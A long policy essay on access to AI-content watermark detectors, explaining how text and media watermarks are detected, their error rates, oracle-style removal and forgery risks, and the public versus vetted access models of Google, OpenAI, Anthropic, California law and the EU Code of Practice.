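# Who should be able to use AI-content detectors, when their answers can help remove the marks

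## How AI marks are checked, and what an answer gives away

An AI-content detector is a program that estimates whether a text, image, video or sound recording came from an AI system. To help with detection, several companies that build these systems now hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in their models' output, and a detector with the right secret key can find it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), from working groups led by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, sets out measures for meeting this requirement. One is an imperceptible watermark on nearly all output, including free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

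*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people without the key cannot read a keyed watermark, so a duty to make content detectable is in practice a duty to run a detection service that answers queries. People disagree about who should be allowed to query that service, because its answers help both those who want to check content and those who want to remove the mark.

### Three kinds of check

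People use the phrase "AI detection" for three rather different procedures, and the dispute over access mostly concerns watermarks.

A watermark check looks for a pattern in the content's words, pixels or sound, which remains when someone copies the content elsewhere. A secret value, called a key, determined the pattern when the model produced the content. The detector needs the same key to test for the pattern, so it works only for marks made with that key. Anthropic's detector can show that the company's model, Claude, was probably involved in writing a text, but it can't show that a person or a competitor's model wrote it.

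Signed file information is a note in a file's metadata that states, for instance, that Claude made or processed an image. The provider signs the note cryptographically, and anyone can verify the signature with published information that can't be used to sign a new one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's checker for these notes is free to all, while its text watermark detection is in private preview for eligible groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. A screenshot drops the signed note, and plain text has nowhere to carry one, which is why the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* accepts a watermark alone for free-form text but generally calls for both a watermark and a signed note for images, audio and video.

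A style classifier uses no key. Companies such as Pangram train software to judge text by its resemblance to AI writing, using habits of phrasing that are common there. The method needs no cooperation from the provider and can work on text that never carried a mark. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) notes that such classifiers perform inconsistently and may wrongly flag some groups, including non-native speakers, more often than others. The paper also mentions that a provider can instead log everything its models write and search the log for matches, but that means storing every conversation.

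### How word choices carry a mark

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather, where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" with little difference to the reader. A watermark uses such choices by replacing the ordinary random number with one computed from a secret key and the few preceding words. The result looks random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can repeat the computation and check how often the words in the text agree with it.

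*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the easiest design to follow. At each position, the key and the preceding token or tokens seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model may still use any word, but the software adds a fixed boost to every green word's score before the draw. A boost of 2, a common setting in the paper's experiments, multiplies the odds of a green word against a red one by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" each had a 50% chance and only "overcast" were green, its chance would rise to 88%. A red word with a 99.9% chance would stay above 99%.

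The mark is concentrated where the wording is free and nearly vanishes where it is not. Sums, most computer code and the titles of famous books leave little room for it. *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained*, by the media company Every, gives an example paragraph of 55 words in which 8 could be swapped for others that work as well. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version and four in the unmarked one. Eight choices are too few to settle whether a text is marked, because if each has an even chance of matching, seven or more will match by luck about once in 28 times.

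Claude and Google's Gemini use a different design, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed. The software samples candidate words from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the most recent tokens (four in the published experiments) determine whether a candidate scores 0 or 1. The higher score wins each pairing, ties are broken at random, and the final winner is added to the text. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. With two candidates per pairing, this procedure leaves every word's probability unchanged on average over the random seeds, whereas the green-list boost changes the probabilities. Providers concerned about text quality therefore tend to prefer tournaments or other methods with the same property.

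### From matches to a verdict

A detector needs the key, but not the model, to check a text for either mark. It repeats the keyed computation at every position and adds up how well the words agree with the results. For the green-list design, it counts matches, meaning green words.

Unmarked text contains matches too. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position, about a quarter of anybody's words will match by luck, and what counts is the surplus over that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure it with the score

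z = (m − np) / √(np(1 − p))

where n is the number of words, p the chance that an unmarked word matches, and m the number of matches. The top of the fraction is the surplus. The bottom is the standard deviation, which is the usual size of chance variation in the count.

In a text of 200 words, with each word treated as one token and p equal to a quarter, chance alone gives 50 matches on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80 matches, the surplus is 30, and dividing it by 6.1 gives a score of about 4.9. This is above 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, so the detector reports a watermark. An editor who spoils six of the matches leaves 74, which lowers the score to about 3.9 and makes the report negative.

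The threshold also sets the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly reports as marked. For a threshold of 4, the formula gives a rate of about 3 in 100,000. A university system that ran a million honest essays through such a detector should expect about 30 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch more marked essays but raise the number of false alarms to about 1,350.

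These rates are slightly too low, because the formula assumes a bell curve, which match counts follow only roughly. An exact binomial calculation for the 200-word text puts the chance of 75 or more lucky matches at about 6 in 100,000, twice the nominal figure. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem with the score in general. Repetition adds to the error. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article about Barack Obama collects the same lucky match again and again. The usual remedy is to count each distinct combination once. Luan and colleagues do this and also use the exact test. When they set their detector to a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000, it flagged six of a million unmarked texts, fewer than the ten that rate would allow.

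How often a detector misses marked text depends on the text. With a quarter of the vocabulary green and a boost of 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4% of marked passages of about 200 tokens at the threshold of 4. They used a small model, OPT-1.3B, and unedited passages. The misses were mainly predictable passages, where the model nearly recited text from its training data.

For a given share of matching words, the score grows with the square root of the text's length. The 80 matches above are 40% of the words. The same share gives a score of only about 2.4 in a 50-word text and about 9.8 in an 800-word text. Short messages are therefore hard to check at any sensible false positive rate, no matter who has access to the detector.

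The green-list detector counts matches and SynthID-Text averages its tournament scores, but both compare the resulting number with a threshold. Google's *SynthID* documentation describes a detector with two thresholds, so its result can be positive, negative or "uncertain".

### What attackers want and what they can see

Two attacks matter in deciding who should have access to a detector. Removal means changing marked content until the detector no longer finds the mark, as a student might do before handing in an essay. Forgery means making a detector find a provider's mark in content that the provider's model did not produce. A forger could falsely attribute a defamatory text to the provider, or fabricate evidence of compliance with a marking rule.

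Neither attack requires a detector. Anybody can ask another model to rewrite a marked text and hope the mark is gone. Forgers can collect a large body of marked output and try to infer the pattern, or take one marked text and change a name in it. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) calls someone who works without a detector an uninformed attacker. An informed attacker can query the detector and use its answers to guide the next attempt. The risk a provider adds by opening its detector is the extra risk from informed attackers compared with uninformed ones. It depends on the level of access, meaning how much information each answer contains.

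| Level of access | What a user gets for the 200-word text with 80 matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No answer |
| Verdict | "Watermarked" |
| Score for the whole item | 4.9, or the equivalent probability that unmarked text would score so high |
| Score for each part | Which words match the key and which do not |

A score gives away much more than a verdict. A verdict changes only when the number of matches crosses the threshold, but a score changes a little with every match gained or lost, so two queries that differ in a single word reveal roughly what that word contributes. Milis and colleagues accordingly find that access to the overall score works much like access to the score of each word.

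The provider separately chooses how to deliver the answers. Google distinguishes a fully private detector, a semi-private one that stays on the provider's servers and that people query through an online interface, and a public one that people can download. The provider can count and refuse queries to its own server, but not queries that people run on a downloaded copy.

### Detectors as oracles

In computer security, an oracle is a system that uses a secret to answer outsiders' questions without disclosing the secret itself. In an oracle attack on a detector, the attacker repeatedly submits altered content and uses each answer to choose the next alteration. Even answers that carry very little information can be very useful to an attacker, as cryptographers learned from the padding-oracle attack.

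Many encryption systems cut a message into blocks of fixed size and fill up the last block with padding in a set format. After decrypting a message, the receiving server checks the padding and rejects the message if the format is wrong. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that an attacker can decrypt a message just by seeing whether the server rejects what they send. The attacker puts a block of their own in front of an intercepted block and sends both to the server. In the encryption mode Vaudenay studied, changing a byte of the front block changes the corresponding byte of the decrypted text in a predictable way. The attacker tries the 256 possible values of the front block's last byte until the server accepts the padding. They then know what the corresponding decrypted byte must now be, and can work out the original with simple arithmetic. They repeat the procedure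 for each earlier byte.

This takes 128 tries per byte on average, or 1,024 for a block of eight bytes, and the attacker never learns the key. Guessing the whole block at once could take more than 18 billion billion tries. Mike Rosulek's textbook chapter *Padding Oracle Attacks* (LibreTexts) concludes that a server that leaks this one bit "might as well be leaking everything".

A watermark detector is a less precise oracle. Its verdict doesn't reveal anything definite about a particular word, and far from the threshold most small edits don't change it. But the attacker also needs much less from it. In the simplest version of the watermark, each green list depends on one preceding token. Even then, reconstructing every list by brute force would take about 2.5 billion submitted tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000, by the formula that Kirchenbauer and colleagues give. To get one essay past the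 detector, the attacker only has to move that essay across the threshold once.

In cryptography, Vaudenay recommended that the receiver authenticate each message before checking its padding, so that any message altered by an outsider fails immediately and the attacker learns nothing from the failure. This remedy does not work for watermark detectors either, because they cannot reject altered content. People edit, crop and excerpt for honest reasons and still want to know where the material came from.

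The designers of text watermarks already knew about this problem. Luan and colleagues trace it back to 1998, when Jean-Paul Linnartz and Marten van Dijk analysed how much information a watermark detector leaks through repeated yes-or-no decisions and, with Ton Kalker, estimated a secret watermark pattern from a detector's behaviour. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned in their original proposal that a provider with a public detection service would have to watch for users who submit many slight variants of the same text.

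People outside an AI provider can check content for its watermark, or test whether the provider marks its output as promised, only if someone who holds the key answers their queries or publishes a way to check. Someone trying to remove the watermark can use the same answers to learn whether an alteration worked. The provider often cannot tell from a single query whether the person asking wants to check the watermark or remove it.

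## The case for letting anyone check

The most permissive policy is to let anyone use a detector and accept that some users want to remove watermarks. Google now does this for images, video and audio, and California has written a similar policy into law, but neither covers text.

### Google's public portal

In *SynthID Detector* (2025), Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind announced a website where people could upload a file to check it for the company's SynthID watermark. For more than a year, only selected testers could use it. In its *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form*, last updated in June 2026, Google asked applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to apply from a corporate email address. Google dropped these conditions on 7 October 2026, when Kohli announced the public version in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026).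 It is free and available worldwide, though only in English.

Users must sign in through Google, Apple or OpenAI, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). A Google representative confirmed to Simons that there was no other way to log in and no way to check a file without logging in.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the portal accepts 20 file formats for images, video and audio. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google says Apple will join soon. The version launched for testers in 2025 also accepted text, but the public one does not.

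A user gets one of two answers, "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", with no score. For an image, the answer covers the whole file. For video and audio, the portal also shows which segments carry the mark. A positive result doesn't distinguish a file that AI made from one that AI only edited. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) describes Google's sample result, which uses the phrase "made or edited with Google AI" and includes a warning that the file may have changed since then.

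The terms of use provide some protection against oracle attacks by setting unspecified daily limits and banning bulk checking by software. Google deletes an upload after returning the result, but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours. Measures like these may not stop a determined attacker, and they also restrict honest users, especially those who want to test the detector itself.

The public could already query a SynthID detector before October. A guide by the EBU, an association of public-service broadcasters, noted that anyone could put an image or video into Google's Gemini app and ask whether AI had made it. The portal's main addition is reading several companies' marks in one place. The Gemini app recognises only Google's marks, and OpenAI has a separate page for files from its own tools.

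| Public checker | Media | Whose marks it reads | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Sign-in, daily limits, no bulk checking by software |
| Gemini app | Images, video, audio | Google | Sign-in, about 10 checks of each kind in 24 hours |
| OpenAI's page | Images, audio, PDFs | OpenAI | One file at a time on the page, with a programming interface for developers |

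Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists the Gemini app's limits, including a maximum total length of five minutes for video and three hours for audio.

Kitson (2026), in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public*, reports Google's figure of more than a million verification requests a day through the checkers built into Search, the Gemini app and Chrome. That figure predates the portal's opening, so it doesn't include requests made there.

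### California's requirement

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) requires anyone who produces a generative AI system to offer a free detection tool if the system is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. AB 853, passed in 2025, moved the starting date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking requirement also began to apply.

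The tool must let a user assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, a video or a sound recording. This requirement does not cover text, although the act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text. Users must be able to upload a file or link to it, and to use the tool from their own software without visiting the provider's website. The tool must also report any information it finds about the content's origin, such as the system that made it, but withhold anything that could identify the system's user. A provider that breaks the act is liable for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

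Under the act, public access is the default, with an exception for security. A provider may impose "reasonable limitations on access" to prevent or respond to demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its generative AI system. The word "demonstrable" puts the burden on the provider, since a general worry about attackers would hardly be enough. It is less clear whether the exception covers risks to the watermark. Someone who uses the detector to strip the watermark from one picture leaves the system that generated it working as well as before. A provider could reply that the marks are part of the system, since the act requires them. If a court rejected that reading, the exception would give little support to limits meant only to protect the watermark.

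Two other provisions make it harder to control who queries the tool and how often. Providers may not collect or retain personal information from its users, except contact details from people who give feedback and agree to be contacted. But a daily limit per person works only if the provider can tell people apart, which usually means requiring an account. Providers must also let other software call the tool, which fits poorly with a ban on bulk automated checks. OpenAI offers a programming interface for this, and Google has announced one for businesses through its cloud service, separate from the portal. The portal's terms alone don't show whether Google complies, because a company can meet the act's requirements with another tool.

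AB 853 also covers the websites where people come across AI content. From 2027, large social media, file-sharing and messaging platforms and search engines must look for origin information that follows a recognised technical standard, and tell users when they find it. This requirement suits signed file information better than it suits a watermark that only its owner's detector can read.

### Checking without the provider's permission

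The clearest example of why people want to check for themselves involves text, which they cannot check. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the developer of a small European game asked whether the text Gemini wrote for it carried a watermark. The EU's AI Act requires the developer to mark such text. The European Commission's guidelines, which the developer cites, allow a company in this position to rely on the model provider's mark instead of adding its own.

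Someone apparently on Google's staff first answered that the text had no watermark and that Google was not planning one. After checking with colleagues, the same person later posted a correction saying the text was watermarked. Another user asked when the watermarking had begun, adding that "we have no means of checking the text itself". Other developers with the same legal duty asked for written confirmation because the replies contradicted each other. A later reply referred them to Google's compliance documents and confirmed that no public tool could check text from the hosted Gemini models.

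These developers are legally responsible for a property of their product that they can't observe. If the first reply had been right, everyone who relied on the correction would have been breaking the law without knowing it. They could have checked by submitting a few long passages to a public text detector, had there been one. One of them also wrote that the Commission's guidelines require both marking and detection to be available. On that reading, a watermark that only Google can find does not satisfy the rule on its own.

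The same reasoning applies to someone accused of passing off AI work as their own. Suppose a photography competition disqualifies an entry because a detector found a watermark. If the detector is public, the photographer can repeat the check on the original file and on each later version. They may find that the mark first appeared after they used an AI tool to remove a lamp post. That is very different from generating the whole picture, and the competition's rules may allow it. If only the organisers have access, the photographer has to trust the result and can't look for its cause.

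Public access helps an accused person much less when the accusation rests on something other than a watermark, such as a style classifier or a teacher's impression. A watermark detector can then at best find no mark, and the accuser can answer that the mark was removed or that the work came from a system without one. Students accused over an essay also can't use any of the public tools in the table to check plain text. Anthropic keeps its text detector in private preview, and OpenAI is giving researchers access to its text detection first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

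Vetting can exclude journalists even when it is meant to favour them, as the restricted version of SynthID Detector shows. Google required a corporate email address, such as one at the BBC or CNN, and ruled out personal accounts. A freelancer using a personal address would have been ineligible, as would a voter or a small charity wanting to check a suspicious video. On the form, Google directed ineligible people to the Gemini app, which couldn't check for another company's marks. Vetting by the provider also means that a reporter investigating whether Google marks its output properly would need Google's approval to use the detector.

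Simons argues that technology companies should make checking as easy as possible, and criticises the public portal for requiring an account at one of three large companies. The complaint is fair, although an account is a far lower barrier than proof of employment at a news organisation. The sign-in rule also prevents users from checking a file anonymously, which could matter to a journalist working with leaked material.

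### Measuring how often a detector is wrong

A provider that controls all access to its detector also controls what the public learns about the detector's errors. Rijo notes that the documents behind Google's portal contain no accuracy rates. DeepMind researchers have reported high accuracy for one version of the image watermark, but they ran the tests themselves, and the results are for that version rather than the portal.

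When outsiders can run a detector, they can find where it fails. Meta offers a checker for pictures from its Muse Image models, and Constantin reports that in July 2026 Reuters found the checker missed some of these pictures after they were cropped. Cropping is one of the most common edits people make before posting a picture. The reporters needed only marked images, an ordinary editing tool and access to the detector to find this, without knowing how the watermark worked.

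Finding missed marks takes few queries. If a tester crops 100 marked images and the detector misses 20, the true miss rate for images like these is probably between 13% and 29%. The Gemini app allows about ten images a day, so one person could run this test in ten days.

False alarms are much harder to measure, because they should be rare. A tester who checks n unmarked files and gets no false alarms can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 unmarked files with no false alarms, or 300 days for one person limited to ten images a day. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 files, or more than 80 years. Volunteers could divide the work, but the portal's terms forbid using software to submit the files.

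With the public access Google offers, people can therefore discover that a detector fails after a common edit, but they can't run enough checks to establish how often it wrongly flags human work as AI-generated. That error rate matters more to anyone facing an accusation. Measuring it requires either a large allowance of checks for auditors, which is a form of vetted access, or a detector that people can run on their own computers. Supporters of open detection can reasonably answer that a provider can offer both public and vetted access, with a small number of checks for everyone and a large number for auditors.

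### How many people a public detector informs

Kohli presents opening the portal as a way to help people make "informed decisions about what to trust". This is the simplest argument for public access, because marks are meant to tell people where content came from and inform only those who can read them. California's act follows the same logic by requiring a detection tool along with the mark.

The available figures suggest that access alone achieves only part of this, because most people who see a marked picture never check it. Google said in May 2026 that it had marked over 100 billion images and videos, and the total had passed 180 billion by the time the portal opened in October. The total grew by very roughly half a billion a day, while people ran about a million checks a day.

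Checks can be useful even if few people run them, because one person who tests a widely shared fake can post the result for everyone else. Trivial images that are obviously artificial don't need testing. The argument depends on somebody checking the content that matters, soon enough and with an answer that others can confirm. Public access suits this well, because nobody can predict who will first suspect a picture, and any reader who doubts a published result can upload the same file. For everything else, automatic labels on the platforms would reach far more people than a website they have to visit.

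Keeping the detector private would not have kept the watermark safe. The EBU's guide mentions that internet users had already built tools that they claim remove SynthID marks. These claims prove little, but attackers can try to remove the marks even if the provider denies them access to the detector.

### When no watermark is found

A serious objection to public detectors is that people will take "not detected" as proof that a human made the file. Somebody could generate a picture with a system that doesn't use SynthID, run it through Google's portal and post the result as evidence that the picture isn't AI-generated. A larger, more trusted detector would make this more convincing.

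Google anticipates the mistake on the portal itself, stating that "This is not a general AI detector" and that it can find marks only from companies that have adopted the technology. According to Rijo, Google adds in its FAQ that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI, because the file may come from a system that doesn't use SynthID or didn't yet use it when the file was made, or because heavy editing may have weakened the mark. Google also advises users to collect more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

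A negative result may be weak evidence that a picture wasn't made by AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people submit 1,000 suspicious pictures, 500 of them made by AI. Of those 500, the portal can read the marks of the systems that made 200, and the detector finds the mark in 180.

| | AI made it | A human made it | Share made by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 500 | 500 | 50% |
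| Watermark detected | 180 | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| Watermark not detected | 320 | 500 | 39% |

A positive result is nearly conclusive if false alarms are rare and nobody has forged the mark. A negative result lowers the chance that AI made the picture only from 50% to 39%. That chance would fall further as more companies joined. If the portal could read the marks on 400 of the 500 AI pictures and found 90% of them, it would be about 22%. It would rise if people who wanted to deceive others removed the marks first, as they have the most reason to.

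Warnings help only if people read them, and Google's own are inconsistent. Its help page for the Gemini app says that if the app finds no SynthID watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image or video, though another company's might have. Further down, the page says that a watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. The first statement is therefore too strong, because the app could also find no watermark in a heavily edited picture from Gemini. If Google's help writers can make this mistake, ordinary users will too.

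If access were restricted, fewer people would make this error, and trained fact-checkers are presumably less prone to it. But a negative result would be no more informative, and the public would have to rely on reports of a test they couldn't repeat. Better wording would address the problem more directly. A result could name the companies whose marks the detector looked for and state that it can't rule out the others, so anyone who posted it as proof of authenticity would also be posting its limits. A dishonest user could still crop out the warning, but with a public detector, any reader who has the file could run the check again and see the full result.

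## The case for limiting detection to vetted users

Google's public portal does not accept text, and California's act does not require a detector for text. The EU requires text detection but lets providers restrict it to approved organisations, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Supporters of this restriction can argue that regulators, journalists and researchers do most of the checking that matters to the public, and that a text detector open to everyone would mainly help people who want to strip a watermark or accuse somebody on weak evidence.

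### What the EU Code requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to make AI output "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", but it doesn't specify who must be able to detect it. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does specify this for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's web page on the code. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the code, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

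The Code makes open access the default. Under Commitment 2, signatories must provide a detector for every kind of mark they use, and the general public must be able to use it if they may come across the content. The detector must be free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users and substantial running costs may charge for unusually heavy use. No provider may charge or limit the number of requests from regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, trusted flaggers (organisations with official status for reporting illegal content), independent researchers, educational institutions or civil society groups.

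Sub-measure 2.1.2 makes two exceptions to public access. One covers closed settings, such as a professional tool whose output stays among a few people, so only they need a detector. The other covers free-form text, meaning plain text outside a file such as a PDF. A provider may restrict watermark detection for such text to the extent that detection is less reliable and robust and "may produce misleading or low-confidence results". The provider must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and the Code names the same groups that get unlimited free access. A restriction may last only until more reliable text detection becomes the state of the art. The Code sets no date for this, but the EU's AI Office will review it at least every two years.

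Sub-measure 1.1.2, which requires the text watermark, presents restricted access as a way to "compensate for the potential lower reliability" of the mark. The restriction limits who can act on a detector's mistakes, though it doesn't make the detector more accurate.

The Code's commitments for providers never mention oracle attacks, though two passages come close. Sub-measure 2.1.3 requires good cybersecurity practice where "uncontrolled access" could compromise the security of the marks, and Measure 3.3 encourages rate limits against malicious use. Both apply to images as well as text, and neither expressly permits a provider to deny the public access. The permission to restrict text detection therefore depends on that detection being unreliable. A provider that developed a dependable text watermark would lose the permission, even if its detector's answers were as useful to attackers as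 before.

### Who can check text now

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text and that it would "soon be offering a watermark detection API", an interface that lets other software query the detector. By 3 December it had extended the watermark to many older models, but it still described detection as a private preview. Organisations register their interest through a form. Anthropic's examples of eligible groups are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, which is nearly the same list as the Code's. It also admits selected enterprises that must check the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act. Anthropic plans to widen access over time but has not given a date. The watermark applies worldwide, so a charity in Kenya may receive marked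 text without clearly belonging to any of these groups.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Rijo (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and to let business customers anywhere switch the mark on for select models. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. Approved users learn only whether the detector found the company's watermark. OpenAI says it is keeping the tool off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", which matches the reason given in the Code.

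Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, suggests that a newsroom could qualify for access. The Code goes further. Its list of experts includes media organisations, so a signatory must admit a newsroom that has a legitimate need and passes verification.

Google marks most of its AI-generated text, but no public tool can check text from the hosted Gemini models, according to Google's developer forum. Google has released code for its text watermark (InfoQ, 2026). Developers can use that code to mark and check text from their own models, but they can't check text from Gemini without its key.

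### Keeping answers from attackers

Anyone can use a public detector, and people who reach the usage limit on one account can open another. If access is limited to vetted organisations, the provider knows who they are, and they risk losing access if they misuse the detector. Regulators can still test whether the provider marks its output, and newsrooms can still investigate suspicious texts, so much of the accountability remains.

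Restricting access is also easier to reverse than opening it. A provider can admit more users later, but it can't take back answers that attackers have already used to strip marks or develop a removal tool. Changing the key would protect only future text, and the provider would have to keep testing for the old key because the Code requires any replacement detector to recognise content marked earlier.

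The risk of forgery adds a little to this argument. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, describes a trade-off between resisting removal and resisting forgery. A mark that survives heavy editing can also survive a change in the text's meaning, so a malicious statement can appear to come from the AI provider. Marks that nobody can forge, such as signed file information, are easy to remove. With an open detector, a forger could confirm before publishing that the altered text still tests positive. But changing one name in a long text will hardly ever remove the mark, so many forgers wouldn't need to check.

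OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public checker for images in May, and the company added audio in July. People can use those answers to help remove marks too, so OpenAI does not treat public verdicts as too dangerous in general. Anyone who defends vetting for text alone has to show either that answers help attackers more with text than with images, or that something else about text justifies the difference.

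The security argument also depends on approved users keeping the detector's answers to themselves, which even users acting in good faith may fail to do. If a university connects the detector to its essay-submission system and shows students the result, every student can query the detector once per submission, and more often if the system accepts drafts. A fact-checking group could open the detector to even more people by offering a public page that forwards texts to the provider.

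The Code makes such a leak worse than it has to be, because providers may not limit the number of requests from the groups it wants them to admit. An attacker who gets hold of a newsroom's login could send thousands of variants of one essay, whereas a public user might be limited to ten checks a day. Kirchenbauer and colleagues advised providers to watch for such variants, but this would be hard because the Code also requires providers to delete submitted content immediately after the check. They may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. A provider could notice that a small newspaper had made 50,000 requests overnight, but would find it harder to tell whether the newspaper had submitted 50,000 articles or one article with small changes.

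Vetting still limits abuse when an approved user carelessly shares access, because the provider can close the account once it notices. Until then, the leak helps only the people who know about it, and mainly with the texts they submit. Vetting makes large-scale abuse less likely and easier to trace, but a provider that admits thousands of schools should expect some of the detector's answers to reach students.

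### Short and edited texts

The reliability argument has better evidence. OpenAI set its detector to a false positive rate of 1% and tested it on unedited passages about psychology. Rijo reports that it found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). The detector performed substantially worse on mathematics.

Editing a text can make its mark much harder to detect. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a report in the newspaper China Science Daily, gives OpenAI's results for 400-token texts. Detection fell from 92% to 66% when testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter.

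These rates matter most when few of the tested texts are watermarked. Suppose a school system checks 10,000 essays of this length, and 500 contain OpenAI's watermark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags about 95 of the other 9,500.

| Words replaced in the marked essays | Marked essays flagged | Unmarked essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | 95 | 17% |
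| 10% | 330 | 95 | 22% |
| 25% | 85 | 95 | 53% |

If the students who used AI changed a quarter of the words in their essays, most of the students the detector flagged would be innocent.

A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss many more marks. Under the bell-curve approximation, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would cut detection of unedited 400-token passages from 95% to somewhat under 40%. With images, a provider can set a strict threshold and still find most marks if the watermark is strong enough. With a few hundred words of text, it must either accuse too many people or miss too many marks.

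Trained users can get more reliable results from the same detector. They might require two separate 400-token passages to test positive before treating an essay as marked. If errors in the two passages were independent, this rule would wrongly flag about one of the 9,500 unmarked essays and still catch about 423 of the 500 unedited marked ones. Someone who pastes in a single paragraph and reads a one-word result will not run this second check.

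But the provider could build such a procedure into a public tool that rejects short texts, requires two passages and shows the expected number of false alarms next to the result. A test's error rate does not depend on who runs it, so the reliability argument supports rules for using the detector more directly than it supports limits on who may use it.

Unlike better instructions, the list keeps down the number of tests. People use Google's existing checkers about a million times a day. If they checked text as often, and nearly all of it was unmarked, a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag almost 10,000 texts a day. The two-passage rule would still leave about 100 false alarms a day.

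The Code allows the restriction only until text detection improves, so it also matters who controls the improvement. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) compares textGrain, OpenAI's design, with older ones, including Gumbel-max, in which the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word. textGrain leaves some of the choice to chance, so the model can still give varied answers to the same prompt.

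Suppose that as a text of n tokens gets longer, editing leaves a share of roughly n^−p of the positions marked, and the model's uncertainty about each next word, meaning one minus the probability of the likeliest word, is roughly n^−q. In the basic version of textGrain, no test can reliably find the mark once p + q exceeds 1/2. For Gumbel-max the limit is 2p + q = 1, which allows heavier editing whenever q is above zero. In a text of 10,000 tokens where the likeliest word has a probability of about 84% at every step, q is 0.2. If one ignores constant factors, textGrain then needs about 6% of the marked positions to survive, and Gumbel-max about 2.5%.

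This result concerns very long, heavily edited texts and doesn't establish which design works better on a student's essay. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID, but has published no figures for the comparison. Still, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also construct a simple design that leaves as much to chance as textGrain does and remains detectable in a case where textGrain is not. Part of textGrain's weakness therefore comes from how OpenAI built it. A provider can make its watermark harder to detect for its own reasons, then use the poor detection to justify keeping the public out. Unless the AI Office checks whether better methods are available, the Code's time limit puts little pressure on providers.

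### Marks on people's own work

Even a correct positive result is easy to misread. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will get a strong positive for an argument that is entirely their own.

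Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could put an AI signature on them. This risk is real for translation but smaller for proofreading, where Claude changes only a few words and may leave too little of a mark to detect. The law also distinguishes such help from full generation. Puccetti points out that Article 50(2) exempts AI in an assistive role, which may include standard editing and grammar correction, but does not define the term. A detector can't apply that distinction, so it may report a mark on a text that the provider had no legal duty to mark.

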